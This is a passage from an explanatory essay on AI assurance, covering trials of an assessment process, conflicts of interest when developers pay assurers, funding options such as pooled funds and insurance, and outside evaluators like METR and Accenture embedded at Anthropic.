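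The team tried the process on two systems, each in an organization with more than 1,000 employees. One was a tool for labeling business documents that a private company had already abandoned. The team interviewed four people at the company. A leader described a push to show that the business was doing something with AI, and a designer said they were "building something that no one was asking for". No bounty hunter would have reported this problem, since the software might have worked as its developers intended.

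The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing, and the team interviewed seven people about it. One user wanted to know how the model's decisions would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, so some of its early history was hard to recover. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance is most useful early, when problems are cheaper to fix and people still remember why they made their choices.

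These anecdotes are encouraging, but they barely test whether the process works. Kim and colleagues used the first system to design the scoring guide, so it wasn't an independent trial. They collected no data on either system's performance, so they couldn't test the half of the process that examines results. They interviewed nobody from the communities the systems affected. Two experts from the financial industry thought the process would be easy to use, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would require following organizations for years to see whether their systems improved.

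### When the examined company pays

An assurer that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while also auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve this, because the assurer can still lose future work.

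In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An assurer whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an assurer that specialized in them could hardly meet that limit without other kinds of customers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI. They don't endorse a particular alternative to payment by the client, but they want progress toward one by the end of 2026.

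| Arrangement | Who chooses the assurer | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary contract | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled funding | An independent fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors |
| Mandatory purchase | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The developer |
| Public buyer | A government body | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |
| Insurer | The insurer, or the customer with its approval | The insurer or the customer, partly through premiums |

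Koivula and Tlaie favor a fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. Even $10 million would buy about ten AAL-2 audits at the rough price above. The fund would select the assurers and move them to a different company after a set period. This removes the direct commercial tie between assurer and company, but a company could still leave the fund or withhold information. Rotation also gives up knowledge that an assurer may have spent years acquiring.

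If the law requires companies to buy assurance, they can't opt out, but they can still choose the most lenient evaluator. Licensing evaluators is one remedy, and having a fund or regulator assign them to companies is a more direct one.

A government can also use its position as a customer by refusing to buy AI for hospitals or the military without an audit at a stated level, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This avoids imposing a new rule on the whole industry, but it doesn't affect developers that don't want government contracts. A government that examines models itself has no fee to lose, but it may struggle to recruit experts and may not want to embarrass an industry it is promoting.

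For the largest developers, a compulsory levy paid into an independent fund looks like the best combination, provided the law also gives the fund's assurers a right of access.

### What insurers offer

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a better reason than the developer to want an accurate assessment. Some insurers already sell cover for AI. Armilla's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together* advertises AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London and other insurers, with lower premiums and better terms for customers that have strong governance. In *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, published by Armilla, Dawson and Wahl (2026) argue that insurers should base their decisions on assurance and test results. Another company, AIUC, has proposed a standard under which insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

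Insurers consider the type of AI system, the decisions it makes, the harm it could do and the safeguards around it, according to techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance*. This account comes from a trade association and companies that sell insurance. Claims records showing that customers who passed testing later had fewer losses would be more convincing evidence. Some insurers are moving to exclude harm from AI from their policies altogether.

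Partnership on AI doubts that insurance can create demand for assurance quickly. Insurers need reliable assessments before they can price the risk, while assurers would like insurers to create the demand needed to fund better assessments. Insurance also mainly covers legal liability, so it does little about harm that nobody can successfully sue over.

Suppose an insurer covers a customer's AI agent for up to $10 million, and a $500,000 audit of the underlying model would lead to repairs that reduce the chance of a full claim from 5% to 3% a year. The insurer would save an average of $200,000 a year, so it would not recover the cost of the audit in the first year. If it covered 50 customers who used the same model, it would save an average of $10 million a year and would have good reason to pay for the audit. But one flaw could then produce 50 claims at once, totaling $500 million. The insurer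 also has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds its policy limits. Insurers are therefore better suited to paying for assurance against everyday business losses than against catastrophes.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic began arranging for outside evaluators to work inside the company. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would test models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. That averages $200 million a year each, four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie proposed. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic pays Accenture while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money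 helping businesses adopt AI, which may give it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, got broader access the following month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports. But Anthropic can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

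METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how these terms work in practice. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's judgment about what it means.

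The work also uncovered an omission that no bounty would have. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had considerably sped up its research, though by less than a factor of two. METR could also read a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two and in which Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but only someone who had read the private version could see how much uncertainty the statement left out.

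*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but not the concern that Anthropic can revoke access. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, whom banks can't dismiss.

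*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, though many people question the field's independence and the state of its science. If one evaluator works for several developers, each developer can legitimately worry that its secrets will reach a rival, so it matters who decides what counts as a secret.

For now, Anthropic makes that decision about its own information. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to an arbitrator, or eventually to a body that sets standards for auditors. They would also give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Any delay in publication needs a firm limit. Waiting three months to publish a training method harms nobody, but customers may need a warning within days about a model they already use.
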